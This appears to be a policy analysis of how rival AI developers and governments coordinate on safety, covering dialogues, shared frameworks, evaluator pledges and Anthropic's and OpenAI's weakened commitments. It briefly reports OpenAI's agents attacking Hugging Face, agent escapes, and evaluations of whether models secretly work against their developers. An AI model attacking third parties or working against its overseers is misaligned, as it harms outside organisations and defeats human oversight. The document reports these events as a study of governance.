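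China announced an AI dialogue with the United States after the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the two governments had also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. These are talks between officials, so developers are not automatically included.

The companies may have to supply much of the knowledge, however. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis written between the two summits, describes a gap between expertise and authority in both governments. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, knew most about evaluating frontier models but could not stop a release. The five developers that let it test their models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI) did so voluntarily. Security agencies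 had more authority but less experience of testing models. China had several ministries with an interest in the subject but no evaluator with clear authority.

An earlier government dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little, and two accounts agree that the delegations were badly matched. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Asia Society analysis faults both delegations, because generalist diplomats and security staff led the American side too.

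Singer wants the US government to work closely with frontier developers in the new talks. He suggests that the two countries compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialised biological knowledge they feed into models. Developers can tell officials which details are too sensitive to share, but they also have a reason to call a fact sensitive when it is merely embarrassing. Singer warns officials to keep the companies' interests in mind.

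Using company experts is also politically risky. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society. His removal will probably make officials more reluctant to put a developer's employee on a delegation to Beijing.

Nuclear safety is a better example of cooperation. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for information that could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. They and Anthropic also built software that detects dangerous requests, and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is helping to share the method with other developers. The Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks may also be among the easier subjects for early talks between the US and China, since neither government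 wants such knowledge to spread.

American and Chinese officials can agree that both countries will test for a danger, but the developers have to contain their models, run many of the tests and decide what to do when an agent escapes. No official channel lets American and Chinese developers discuss this work directly. They could arrange their own talks, but export controls restrict the technical information American companies may share with China, so those companies' lawyers would have to approve the agenda.

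### How to run a dialogue

Guest and colleagues wrote their guidance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, for meetings of American and Chinese experts who do not represent their governments. They recommend that organisers:

- raise money from non-partisan sources and choose a fairly neutral location, such as Singapore or Switzerland;
- keep confidential who said what, and consider publishing only some of the participants' names;
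- include people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two powers;
- divide participants into working groups when the main discussion reaches a deadlock;
- provide translators, or ask experts to write a shared glossary of safety terms;
- consider publishing a summary afterwards.

The summary matters because it shows people outside the room that experts on both sides are worried. The 2023 Geneva meetings followed several of these recommendations by using a Swiss venue, a private mediator and strict confidentiality. But the organisers published no summary at the time, so the talks could not reassure anyone else until a newspaper found out about them.

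Guest and colleagues also advise organisers to make sure participants understand how little influence each of them has. If a Tsinghua professor argues for caution and a Chinese company releases a risky model the next month, an American participant should not take this as a broken promise. The same applies within the United States, since a policy specialist from OpenAI does not decide when the company trains its next model.

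The guidance draws on studies of comparable meetings, research on Track II diplomacy and the three researchers' own experience, but it does not measure which practices produced results. It is also of limited use for virtual diplomacy, because Guest and colleagues tell organisers to encourage a joint search for the truth instead of negotiation. That suits scientists who need to agree on what a danger is, but executives who want a common rule will eventually have to negotiate, and they will need people with the authority to accept a draft.

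### Which safety topics rivals can share

A meeting about safety can also help someone build a more powerful model. Guest and colleagues give three reasons to worry about this: companies may refuse to send staff if they expect to lose secrets, faster progress leaves less time to prepare, and coordination is harder when more organisations have advanced knowledge. They recommend focusing discussions on concepts and setting ground rules against sharing technical specifics.

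Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four areas of research more closely and asked what could go wrong in each. They consider four risks:

- **Faster progress for everyone.** Some safety methods also make models more useful. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers, for instance, makes it both better behaved and a better product.
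- **A relative gain for the rival.** The leader may teach a competitor more than it learns.
- **Exposed secrets.** A test of whether a model can help make a nuclear weapon may itself contain sensitive information.
- **Opportunities for sabotage.** Someone could hide a way in, known as a backdoor, in software that the two sides build together.

They conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be the most suitable for cooperation. Verification methods check claims about an AI system, for example that a developer has kept to an agreed limit. Rivals gain from a trustworthy method even when they distrust each other, and may need it more because of that distrust. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps for running and reporting a test, which two companies can share without exchanging their models.

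The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to this conclusion. Bucknall and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify arms-control agreements. In the early 1960s the United States also shared the basic design of locks that prevent anyone from detonating a warhead without permission. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had them.

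A developer could share a method for detecting an agent's escape because the public reaction to a rival's accident would hurt that developer too. The case for sharing is weaker when a method depends on how a particular model works, since explaining it may reveal part of the model's design.

The study is about governments and researchers in rival countries, and it does not rank the benefits of cooperation in each area. It is also not wholly independent of the organisations that run dialogues, since two of its contributors work for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and a third, Singer, organises Track II meetings between American and Chinese experts. These contributors know the practical difficulties of dialogue well, but they also believe in it.

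### Small groups and wide ones

A group of three companies has 3 pairs of members that must trust each other, a group of six has 15, and a group of ten has 45. Each new member also brings its own lawyers and commercial concerns. This helps to explain why only three companies are drafting SAFA's functions.

What companies have to give up also affects which of them take part. The six FMF members needed about a year to agree on sharing secrets, but ten companies and six governments could sign the Paris Call while its harder details were still unwritten.

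Whether a small group of companies covers enough of the danger depends on how the danger is spread among developers. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 18%. Strict rules that halve the risk at three of them lower the total to about 16%. Weaker rules that cut the risk by a quarter at all ten lower it to about 14%, so the wider group does better in this case.

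If the three leaders each have a 5% risk and the other seven each have a 0.5% risk, the chance of an accident starts at about 17%. Strict rules for the three leaders reduce it to about 10%, while weaker rules for all ten reduce it to only 13%.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that the leading developers cause much of the present risk, which is a reason to start with a small group of companies. But that could change as open-weight and Chinese models improve.

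A wide membership also offers some legal protection, though only for certain agreements. If any developer can join a standards body and vote on its rules, rivals will find it harder to argue that the leaders wrote the rules to shut them out. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors call for open participation and a transparent procedure for this reason. Wide membership doesn't protect an agreement to slow development in the same way, because adding members would make the agreement more effective but leave customers with fewer alternatives.

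SAFA could let a small group draft its rules and give other developers a vote before the rules take effect. FINRA, the body SAFA is modelled on, reserves board seats for small, medium-sized and large brokers, and gives more seats to people from outside the industry than to brokers. A similar arrangement would let an open-model developer such as Mistral vote on the threshold that determines whether SAFA evaluates its models.

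## Whether the practice has spread between companies

So far, companies outside the leading group have been more willing to sign pledges than to join channels, although a developer such as Mistral would gain from a vote in a standards body. Several pledges have gained signatories, mostly around government summits. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the longest-running channel between rival developers, gained two members in 2024 and appears to have gained none since.

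### How many companies have adopted what

The number of companies that have adopted the practice means little without the number that could have, and there is no agreed list of AI developers. The best substitute is the 20 organisations that have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments obtained at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They include all six FMF members and rivals such as Mistral, Nvidia and xAI, but only three Chinese developers.

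In the table, "parallel policy" means that several companies did the same thing without having to deal with each other.

| Practice | First count | Latest count | Out of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF membership | 4, July 2023 | 6, May 2026 | 20 Seoul signatories | Diplomacy |
| Cross-evaluation of models | 2, August 2025 | No third company known | 20 Seoul signatories | Diplomacy |
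| Open Secure AI Alliance | 37, July 2026 | 38, July 2026 | No fixed list | Partly diplomacy |
| White House commitments | 7, July 2023 | 16, July 2024 | No fixed list | Parallel policy |
| Seoul commitments | 16, May 2024 | 20, December 2025 | No fixed list | Parallel policy |
| Published safety framework | 1, September 2023 | 12, December 2025 | 20 Seoul signatories | Parallel policy |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | 17, December 2024 | No later count known | No fixed list | Parallel policy |

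Membership of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a measure of diplomacy because members meet regularly and have agreed to send each other warnings. The forum has expanded only once, when Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to its news list. Companies signed the Seoul commitments the next day, so the summit may have prompted both steps.

The channel's funding has grown, but it has not expanded to more companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), operating revenue rose from $2 million to $3 million in a year, and more than half of spending went on programmes in both years. Each of the six members had one board seat.

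Some companies that have not joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could probably meet its demanding entry requirements. According to its *Membership* page, the FMF asks applicants to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that a safety review can delay a release, and support the FMF financially for at least three years. For membership, the FMF's *Our mission* now defines a "frontier" model as any general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company can therefore be somewhat behind the leaders and still qualify. Nobody outside the FMF seems to know whether it has turned anyone away.

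The White House commitments grew faster, with eight companies joining the original seven in September 2023 and Apple following in July 2024. But each company made its promises to the government and could keep most of them without speaking to another signatory. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) quotes Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' replies after a year and doubted whether the commitments had changed their behavior.

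Governments also recruited the companies in Seoul. The UK government announced that it and South Korea had "secured" the promises of the first 16 companies. Eight of the 16 had already made a promise to a government six months earlier, when they agreed at the Bletchley summit to give deeper access to future models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Chinese companies signed their own AI Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. A Carnegie Endowment article, which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among its resources, describes how these commitments mirror the Seoul text. The wording may well have been copied from that text, but this would not be evidence that Chinese and American developers negotiated with each other.

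### A wave of safety frameworks, then a halt

More companies have adopted safety frameworks than have joined any one channel between leading developers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 in both its March edition and its December update.

Most of the 12 frameworks came out within a few weeks. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than half of them announced that year. If both counts refer to the same companies, at least seven frameworks appeared between January and March 2025. The Seoul deadline was the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February.

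In Rogers' account of diffusion, a practice that spreads by contact usually starts slowly, speeds up as more people hear from adopters, and levels off when few are left to persuade. Among the 20 signatories, by contrast, adoption stopped when eight had yet to publish a framework for severe risks. METR lists six that had published nothing of the kind: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI on its own devices.

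The number of companies publishing frameworks rose suddenly before a deadline and then stopped growing, which suggests that the summit caused most of the increase. Further growth would be even weaker evidence that companies influence each other, because California law now requires large developers to publish frameworks.

### A second club

The clearest sign that the practice of forming channels has spread is an alliance made up mostly of organisations outside the FMF. Nvidia and 36 others founded the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Raj's *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir* reports that members plan to build and share open-source security tools, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among the founders. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started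 by Nvidia* (2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi company G42 joined on the same day.

Six companies had published a safety framework without joining the FMF: Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Four of them are now in the alliance, with xAI represented by its owner, SpaceX. Microsoft is the only FMF member among the alliance's founders, so it is the main way either group could learn from the other.

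The alliance only partly passes the four-part test for virtual diplomacy. Some members compete to build AI models, but others, such as Siemens and DoorDash, do not, and in July it was too early to know whether the members would keep meeting. They also share a commercial cause. Days earlier, 25 companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight models, amid rumours that US regulators might ban some of them. Nvidia argued that the attack on Hugging Face had shown the need for such models, because the safeguards on closed models had blocked Hugging Face's attempts to investigate it. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions.

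### Four ways a practice can spread

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how societies take up AI, restates their three answers: rules and dependence on other organisations force them to conform, uncertainty leads them to imitate each other, and shared professional norms lead them to act alike.

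Political scientists who study how laws spread between governments usually distinguish learning, imitation, competition and coercion. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden (2008) found signs of all four in the antismoking rules of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and the effect of imitation was the shortest-lived. Practices can also spread between companies in these four ways, and each should leave different evidence.

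**Learning** means that a company adopts a practice because it has seen good results elsewhere. A company that is learning waits long enough to see results, then keeps what worked and drops what failed. For example, Anthropic used the 2025 cross-evaluation to improve its own tests. Other developers could also learn from the published results. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, OpenAI calls the exercise the first of its kind, but no other pair of developers seems to have tried one.

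**Imitation** means copying another company because that company is respected or because the imitator is unsure what else to do. An imitator may adopt a practice before anybody knows whether it works. It is also likely to borrow wording, including parts that do not suit its own business.

**Competition** means that a company responds to a rival's gain in customers, investors or staff. If competition is the cause, companies that sell to the same buyers should act at about the same time, while those in other markets should not. Competition can make companies less cautious as well as more cautious. OpenAI's 2025 rule on relaxing its safety requirements in response to a rival is openly competitive.

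**Coercion** means that somebody with power over a company makes it adopt a practice. Adoptions then bunch around a deadline, companies not under that power don't adopt the practice, and it weakens when the pressure ends. The safety frameworks of early 2025 did bunch around a deadline. Coercion is a form of diffusion between companies if the pressure comes from another company, such as a large customer that requires audits of its suppliers. If a government orders all the companies to act, the order is a common cause.

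The professional norms that DiMaggio and Powell describe are harder to classify as spread between companies, because they can reach every company from one outside source. METR says it introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. It has since written example drafts and offered to help developers prepare their own. Two companies that followed the same adviser could produce similar documents without reading each other's.

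The same tests apply to changes in a practice after a company adopts it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes such a test for revisions of safety policies. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety, but if they are getting used to risk, the revisions should follow competitive events such as a rival's release. The paper offers this only as a partial test, and applying it would require more revisions than companies have published so far.

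### Staff who change companies

Employees can carry a practice to a new company without any formal channel. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and so did METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Anthropic took up METR's idea of a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own framework that December. This may have been easier because former colleagues knew each other's thinking.

Two prominent researchers, Jan Leike and John Schulman, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence. The companies tested each other's models the following summer. By then Schulman had left Anthropic, and both companies had other reasons to run the tests, so the order of events is only weak evidence that the moves led to them.

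Mustafa Suleyman's move from Inflection, which he had co-founded, to run Microsoft's consumer AI business in March 2024 is very unlikely to have spread the practice. Both companies had signed the White House commitments eight months earlier, and Microsoft had helped found the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). If the move had any effect, it was probably on Inflection. Many of its staff left with him, and it is one of the Seoul signatories without a safety framework.

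An employee's move to another company would be good evidence that a practice had spread if the new employer adopted it soon afterward, and if its version shared a detail with the old employer's that other companies' versions lacked. Even then, outsiders would need to know whether the employee had worked on the practice.

### How a common cause can pass for diffusion

In an invented example, ten of 20 AI developers have a tie, such as a shared working group or a former employee, to a company that already admits outside auditors. Within a year, six of the ten developers with ties start admitting auditors, compared with two of the other ten. Developers with ties seem three times as likely to adopt the practice, which looks like diffusion.

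Suppose a government had summoned six of the 20 companies and told them to admit auditors. Five of the six had ties, and all six complied.

| Invented developers | Adopters with ties | Adopters without ties |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| The 6 summoned | 5 of 5 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| The other 14 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

The summoned developers all adopted the practice, whether or not they had ties. Among the rest, the gap in adoption between developers with and without ties shrinks from 40 percentage points to 9. One more adoption among those without ties would have raised their rate to 2 in 9, or 22%, and reversed the gap. Most of the apparent spread came from the government mainly summoning well-connected developers.

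Chance is hard to rule out even with the summoned developers included. If ties had no effect and the eight adopters were spread at random over the 20 developers, at least six adopters would have ties about 8% of the time. Excluding the summoned developers leaves only two adopters among 14 developers, and at least one of the two would have a tie by chance about 60% of the time.

Excluding summoned companies can also hide real diffusion, because some of them might have been about to copy a partner when the invitation arrived. A researcher can tell only from evidence of their plans before the summons, such as a budget, a draft contract or a job advertisement.

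All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had published a safety framework by March 2025, but only 6 of the other 14 Seoul signatories had. All 20 had made the same promise to the same governments, so the promise cannot explain the difference. FMF membership might, because members worked together on what a framework should contain.

But the FMF chooses members that are large, well funded and already publish safety guidelines, so they would probably have met the February 2025 deadline without joining. Three of the six, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit. Amazon and Meta are more informative cases because they joined the FMF in May 2024 and published in February 2025. Other members may have influenced them, but the timing is equally consistent with the two companies responding to the deadline.

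### Signs of copying in the frameworks

If companies copied each other's frameworks, the texts might show it, and METR's comparison of 12 frameworks gives some idea of which parts spread. All 12 include safeguards on how the company releases its models, arrangements for accountability and a plan for updates. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven say that the company will test its models hard enough to avoid underestimating their capabilities.

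The parts that restrict a company most are therefore among the less common. We would expect this if companies were imitating each other for appearances, but the reason could also be innocent, since a company whose models are far from dangerous has less need to plan a halt in development. Cohere, for example, concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory output, while most of the others concentrate on weapons, hacking and AI that automates AI research.

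Some of the frameworks also use similar terms. Google DeepMind built its framework around "Critical Capability Levels" in May 2024, and Amazon used "Critical Capability Thresholds" nine months later. Microsoft grades dangers as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in its first framework. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and could easily have taken the grades from it. But security engineers had rated software flaws with these four words for years, and both companies employ many security engineers.

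The research closest to this question grades the frameworks but does not trace where their contents came from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them on 65 risk management criteria. On 16 of these, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as frontier developers. The researchers suggest that the five could learn from the others, which implies that they had not yet done so. Another possible explanation they give is that companies with weaker models face less pressure.

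The study also found large differences within groups. In a discussion of governance, it gives Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. All four belong to the FMF, whose workshops and papers have covered frameworks since 2024. If membership led companies to copy the best available practice, their scores should converge over time, but one round of scores is not enough to tell whether that is happening.

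The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise describes frameworks that vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. It adds that outside checks on whether companies follow them remain limited. The practice of publishing a framework has spread, but much less is known about whether companies have copied the conduct the frameworks describe.

A direct study of copying would compare each version of every framework, passage by passage and in order of date. It would also need the guidance that METR, the FMF and governments had issued by each date, to tell whether companies borrowed from each other or from a common source. Interviews with the drafters would settle many of the remaining doubts.

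### The embedded-evaluator pledge

One practice, admitting embedded evaluators, has spread between companies quickly and publicly enough for outsiders to follow. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days later, links to his post on X and to four posts by other executives that its signatories welcomed as support.

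Each X post's identification number includes the time of posting, so the links also show the order. Musk posted about an hour after Amodei, Altman after about two and a half hours, Hassabis after nine, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, after nearly thirty.

Endorsement therefore reached four companies in little more than a day. None of them could have been learning from results, because Anthropic had not yet appointed an evaluator. Of the endorsers, only Altman pledged to do the same, on similar terms. The speed and the similar terms suggest imitation or competition. An earlier private conversation could also explain them, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing safety for several weeks.

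After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit work on site for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers published their findings 17 days before Amodei's essay. Anthropic may have taken the idea of having evaluators work on site partly from OpenAI's experience, and then asked for more.

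The next step went through the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that on 29 September the signatories of the Accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". By then Trump had supported the idea of outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The Accord extended a weaker version of the pledge to Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, because an external auditor need not have lasting access or a desk in the building.

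The table separates what executives praised from what their companies promised and what they had arranged by early December.

| Company | Endorsed embedded evaluators | Promised | Arranged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 September | Embedded evaluators, then an outside auditor | Accenture named as first evaluator |
| OpenAI | 12 September | Embedded evaluators, then an outside auditor | Four limited assessments |
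| Google | 12 September | Outside auditor | None known |
| xAI | 12 September | Outside auditor, through SpaceX | None known |
| Microsoft | 13 September | None known | None known |
| Meta and Nvidia | None known | Outside auditor | None known |

Five companies had endorsed the idea and two had promised it in its full form, but the arrangements those two had made each fell short in a different way.

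Anthropic promised broad access but chose an evaluator with which it does business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. More than 100 people had signed an AI Evaluator Forum letter asking companies to avoid evaluators with which they have other significant business. Anthropic says that standards for access, reporting and funding remain unsettled, and it has discussed trials with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

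OpenAI mostly chose organisations with fewer such ties but restricted what they could see. The agreements it announced on 16 November differ in length and subject, as the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- **Apollo Research** will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
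- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer follow-up intended for early 2027.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

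Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI also said in a statement to NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. These provisions leave assessors some independence, but thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. In Amodei's plan, checking whether companies keep their commitments was the evaluators' first task.

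It is unclear which event OpenAI was responding to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presents the programme partly as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord. Thezvi says the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge and fears that OpenAI is retreating from it. OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts with assessors, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face had given it a reason to seek them before either document existed.

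The programme's contents give some indication of its origin. Its fixed projects with agreed limits satisfy the Accord's broad wording, but Altman had pledged employee-like access. This suggests that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI's promises more than its actions.

Evaluators may now spread the practice further. METR has examined incidents at OpenAI and has started examining Anthropic's, so it can apply methods that work at one company to the other. Researchers have also begun to describe a common version of the practice. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September, recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. None of OpenAI's four agreements provides for continuous assessment. If several companies included these terms in later agreements, a shared professional standard would be a likelier explanation than one company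 copying another.

### How few cases there are

The evidence comes from one cross-evaluation, one expansion of the FMF, one rival alliance and one pledge that outsiders can follow by date. Even the embedded-evaluator pledge is too small a case for a statistical test. Ten companies outside China have appeared repeatedly in these channels. Six of them signed the Accord, so a government's request could explain whatever they do next about auditors.

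Of the four remaining companies, Microsoft and Amazon have ties to the leading developers through the FMF, while Cohere and Mistral do not belong to it. The strongest evidence of diffusion that these four could provide would be if Microsoft and Amazon admitted embedded evaluators in 2027 and Cohere and Mistral did not. But if every pair of companies were equally likely to be the two that adopted the practice, this result would occur by chance one time in six.

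Internal documents would therefore be more useful than further counts. For example, a dated memo in which Microsoft's managers discussed Anthropic's terms before writing their own would be better evidence that the practice spread between companies than a dozen more signatures on a public pledge.

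## Whether agreements hold when they become costly

A company gives up almost nothing by signing a pledge, but keeping it may later require delaying a product or letting a rival get ahead. Most agreements between AI developers are too recent to have been tested this way. There is more evidence from promises that companies made to governments or the public in view of their rivals, and from an older industry that tried to regulate itself.

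### What companies have shown of their White House promises

Researchers have checked the White House commitments of 2023 more closely than any other joint promise by AI companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers answered each question separately for each company and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team resolved the disagreements and attributed much of the problem to vague wording in the commitments.

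The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-made sound and images, with an average of 92%. Several earned those points only because they make no such models, but the eight that do averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Eleven scored zero and none scored more than two thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The higher figure cannot be right, because even if the other five companies had all scored two thirds, the average would be only 21%.

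All 16 companies belonged to a forum through which they could share information about safety, but only seven could show that members of their forum shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they gave the government non-public information.

The burden of keeping each commitment may explain part of this pattern. Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good advertising, while only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats. But companies can have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, and some of those with low scores for protecting model weights hardly develop models at all.

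A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company may guard its weights well without saying so, or publish a policy that its staff ignore. The scores don't show what companies would have done without the promises. The researchers also didn't look for cases in which a promise got in the way of a launch or a sale, so a company could score highly by keeping only the promises that were easy to keep.

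The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because three of the 30 questions concern sharing information with other companies or through a forum. Every company earned the point for having a forum, so only the other two could separate members from non-members. Even if membership alone earned both points, it would explain only about 7 of the 33 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the earliest signatories, who include all six FMF members, already worked in ways that matched the commitments.

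No later study seems to have repeated the scoring. The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required signatories to publish a framework for severe risks by a set deadline. Ten months after that deadline, eight of the 20 signatories still had not done so.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In April 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, published a Charter that made an unusual promise to its rivals. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Emerging Technology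 Observatory keeps the wording in its collection of AI policy documents.

OpenAI would have decided for itself whether each part of this condition was met. It could conclude that no rival shared its values, or that the rival's chances were slightly below even, and nobody could prove it wrong. OpenAI also had little to lose by making the promise in 2018, when it had no products to give up. By April 2026 investors valued Anthropic at about $800 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). Stepping aside could then have meant handing its business to its closest competitor.

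That month, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out how OpenAI now intends to act. Desmarais found no mention in it of stepping aside. OpenAI instead expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to diplomacy than the old clause, which required nothing of rivals. But the new commitment has no defined trigger, and it does not specify what OpenAI would do if the others refused to cooperate.

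It is unclear whether the Charter's clause still applies. Desmarais treats the new principles as a replacement but does not report that OpenAI withdrew the Charter. A day after the principles appeared, Willison (2026) noted that another promise that depended on AGI had apparently ended. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Microsoft had a contract and a strong reason to negotiate over that term, but no rival had a contract based on the Charter, so OpenAI could stop repeating the Charter's promise without asking anyone.

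Nobody has shown that the clause's condition was met, so it is weak evidence of a broken promise and better evidence that a company can let a costly promise fade before anyone can test it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, came closer to a real test. The 2023 version set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

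The policy changed how Anthropic acted. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had done so at reasonable cost, and that it took precautions when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that came with those safeguards. The standard had excluded only insiders working for highly sophisticated states from the threats it covered, and now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question did not depend on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may be correct, but the company eased its own rule just as the rule took effect, and it did not need any outsider's consent.

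Anthropic made a bigger change in 2026. On 10 February it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the implied promise to pause.

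Anthropic cited the collective action problem as its reason, arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy instead promises weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen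 theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They argue that a company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. They also credit Anthropic with keeping its existing safeguards and promising regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They worry most that Anthropic will now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

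The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy, was not at Anthropic when it made the earlier commitments. Whether a company keeps a promise depends on people who may not have made it and may think it was a mistake.

### The pauses of 2026

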